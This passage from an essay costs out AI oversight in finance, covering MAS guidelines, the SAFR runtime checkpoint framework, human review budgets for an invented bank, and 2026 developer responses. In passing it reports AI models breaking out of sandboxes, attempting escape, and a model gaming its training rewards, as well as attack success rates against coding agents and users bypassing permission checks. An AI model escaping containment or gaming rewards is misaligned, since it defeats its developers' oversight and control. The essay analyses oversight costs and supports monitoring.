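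The November 2025 draft rated risk by impact, complexity and reliance. Hogan Lovells explains that reliance covers how autonomous the system is and how closely people oversee it. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for the Asian securities industry, objected to making complexity a main factor in the rating, arguing that risk comes from how a firm uses AI. This is right about the size of the harm, since a very simple formula can wrongly refuse thousands of overdrafts. But complexity affects how hard it is to measure a system's error rate, so a regulator has some reason to consider it.

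ASIFMA also opposed a proposal that institutions with material AI risk set up a dedicated committee. The final guidelines let them use existing structures that provide adequate oversight. ASIFMA had also warned that a full inventory of AI uses could create an "immense operational burden" and discourage adoption. The final guidelines still require an inventory, which must name the people accountable for each system.

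MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance AI agents need. In the meantime, it has worked with banks and financial technology companies on a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), published in July 2026. SAFR puts a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components: a check of the agent's identity, a repository of the institution's rules, an engine that applies them, and a log that shows any tampering. The engine gives one of four results, which the invented bank might use like this:

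| Result | What happens | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | The action goes ahead | Reading the applicant's own file |
| Observe | The action goes ahead, with a flag for monitoring | Sending a routine reminder |
| Escalate | A person decides | Activating an account after a doubtful passport check |
| Deny | The action does not happen | Sending documents to an address that is not on the application |

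According to Fintech News Singapore, institutions can either have the agent produce a record before each action or put a gateway in front of an existing agent to intercept its outgoing calls. The gateway should be easier for a bank that cannot rebuild its provider's agent.

Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is not regulatory guidance and does not indicate what future guidance will require. SAFR also leaves the institution to write the rules for escalation, which is the expensive choice. For the bank, sending an additional 1 percent of calls to a person adds 1,000 two-minute reviews and about $1,330 in wages a day, over three times the cost of running the monitor.

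In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, suggests choosing which cases people review by the effect on the customer, the value at risk, whether the action is reversible and how uncertain the case is. He also wants banks to collect evidence on where human intervention catches real problems and where it only adds delay. Planted test cases would help show whether a low rate of intervention reflects a reliable agent or inattentive reviewers.

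### "It is not feasible"

When a provider tells the bank that an oversight mechanism is not feasible, it may mean that no known method works or that the method costs more than it wants to spend. The bank can start by asking for a price. No provider can quote one for retracting an email that a stranger has already read, because no method exists. If the provider can quote a price, a method exists and the two sides can negotiate the budget.

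The bank can apply the same check when its own managers say that oversight is unaffordable. Without the agent, staff would process applications by hand at $40,000 a day, while the model costs $1,000 a day. The agent therefore saves $39,000 a day before oversight, and the bank could spend up to that amount on oversight before the agent became more expensive than the staff it replaces. Reviewers at $19,200 a day would use about half of the savings, so the bank can afford them, though it may have better uses for the money.

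**Does a competitor do it?** A competitor's success shows that a result is possible, though a rival may not be able to match it with the system it has. Anthropic reports that in a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI has since updated its product, but it would have trouble arguing that a rate below 5.83 percent is impossible. However, the Claude models also resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode, so OpenAI could not expect the same result just by copying auto mode's classifier.

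**Does the developer add oversight after an incident?** Before July 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. Within little more than a month of discovering the break-ins, it was running a classifier against escape attempts. OpenAI extended its monitoring within a month of discovering the Hugging Face attack. In both cases, the developer already had most of what it needed but had prioritized other work.

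Anthropic could have searched its old records earlier too. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out in a letter that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. By then, one incident had gone undetected for about three months. The letter adds that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The search looks easier in hindsight than it was, since staff knew what to look for only after OpenAI's disclosure. A mechanism built in a hurry may also work badly, and a company may be willing to pay for it only during an emergency.

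An oversight mechanism can become cheaper after its first version. The overhead of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, for example, fell from about 23 percent to 1 percent after engineers redesigned them. A company that rejects a mechanism because the first version is too expensive may be rejecting something that would soon be cheap. The cost of human review is less likely to fall this way, because most of it is wages. A company can do fewer reviews, but each careful review still takes a person's time.

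Some claims of infeasibility pass all these tests. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon argues that monitors have outages like other software, that false alarms wear people out, and that eliminating errors is "as hard a problem as any". He also considers chain-of-thought monitoring highly effective with today's models, in posts quoted by thezvi. The lack of a known method for building a perfect monitor does not justify going without one that stops 8 harmful calls out of 10.

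### The case against heavy requirements

Large firms can spread the cost of building, proving and reworking a mechanism over more customers. At the invented bank's prices, a large bank can justify a monitor if the average harm is at least $59, while a small bank can justify the same monitor only if the average harm is at least about $1,100. Requiring the monitor at both banks would give the large one an advantage unrelated to safety. ASIFMA cites the burden on smaller firms as a reason to let institutions use their existing committees. Its members include many of the largest financial institutions in Asia, which also gain from lighter rules, but these figures support its concern.

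Exempting small banks would leave their customers with less protection from the same kinds of mistake. It would be better for the provider to build the mechanism and prove that it works once, for all its customers. If a hundred small banks shared the monitor's fixed costs equally, each would pay about $9 a day instead of $886, and the break-even harm for a bank with a tenth of the traffic would fall to about $59. The real saving would be smaller, because each bank would still have to connect the monitor to its own systems and pay for some testing.

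The other objection is that people will avoid burdensome oversight by switching to tools that have none. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions already start with permission checks bypassed. According to Anthropic, the payroll software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. If a strict check catches 90 percent of the harmful actions in the work it covers, but a quarter of the work escapes it, it stops about 68 percent of all harmful actions. A lighter check that catches 83 percent, with only 5 percent of the work escaping it, stops about 79 percent.

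This argument is strong against checks that annoy people for little benefit, but much weaker against mechanisms that users barely notice, such as logs and network limits. An employer can also stop staff from turning off a check in its own software, though not from pasting a customer's letter into a chatbot on their phones.

### Who paid in 2026

AI companies have also spent heavily on oversight recently. If the roughly 150 product engineers in Anthropic's spring security drive worked on it for two months, their time was worth about $5 million at the bank's rate of $100 an hour. This estimate excludes the time of researchers who also changed roles temporarily and the cost of delaying new features.

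Oversight also delayed Anthropic's training. In February, the company discarded three days of training for its Mythos Preview model after the model learned to game its rewards. In April, it stopped all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments (the tasks on which it trains models) for about a month while staff rebuilt the system behind them. During that month, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company said it made further pauses after the July incidents to give itself time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes.

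On 7 August, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on several plans for the extra computing that the auto mode classifier needs. It said it planned to do the same for businesses and for developers who use its models through other cloud services. If the bank's provider did this, running the monitor would cost the bank $200 a day instead of $400, and the break-even harm would fall from $48 to $24. The provider would pay for the computing and so have a reason to make it cheaper. Users would also have one less reason to switch the classifier off.

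OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards. Right after the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. Staff then had to decide case by case which workloads could resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

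Altman said OpenAI had shifted computing to both alignment research and monitoring. The 20 percent estimate for monitoring applies only to the computing that OpenAI monitors, so monitoring takes a smaller share of the company's total computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a spokesperson told The Register the overhead reflects internal research.

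The commentator Joshua Saxe, quoted by thezvi, sees OpenAI's pause as ordinary self-interest, since no company wants models that break out of their containers and expose it to lawsuits. thezvi replies that OpenAI had long been less careful than its own interests required. OpenAI's conduct before July fits this, because an alarm on the ExploitGym tests would have cost far less than the pauses that followed. If so, a company may underspend even on preventing harms to itself, and a regulator has less reason to assume that it will spend the right amount on preventing harms to others.
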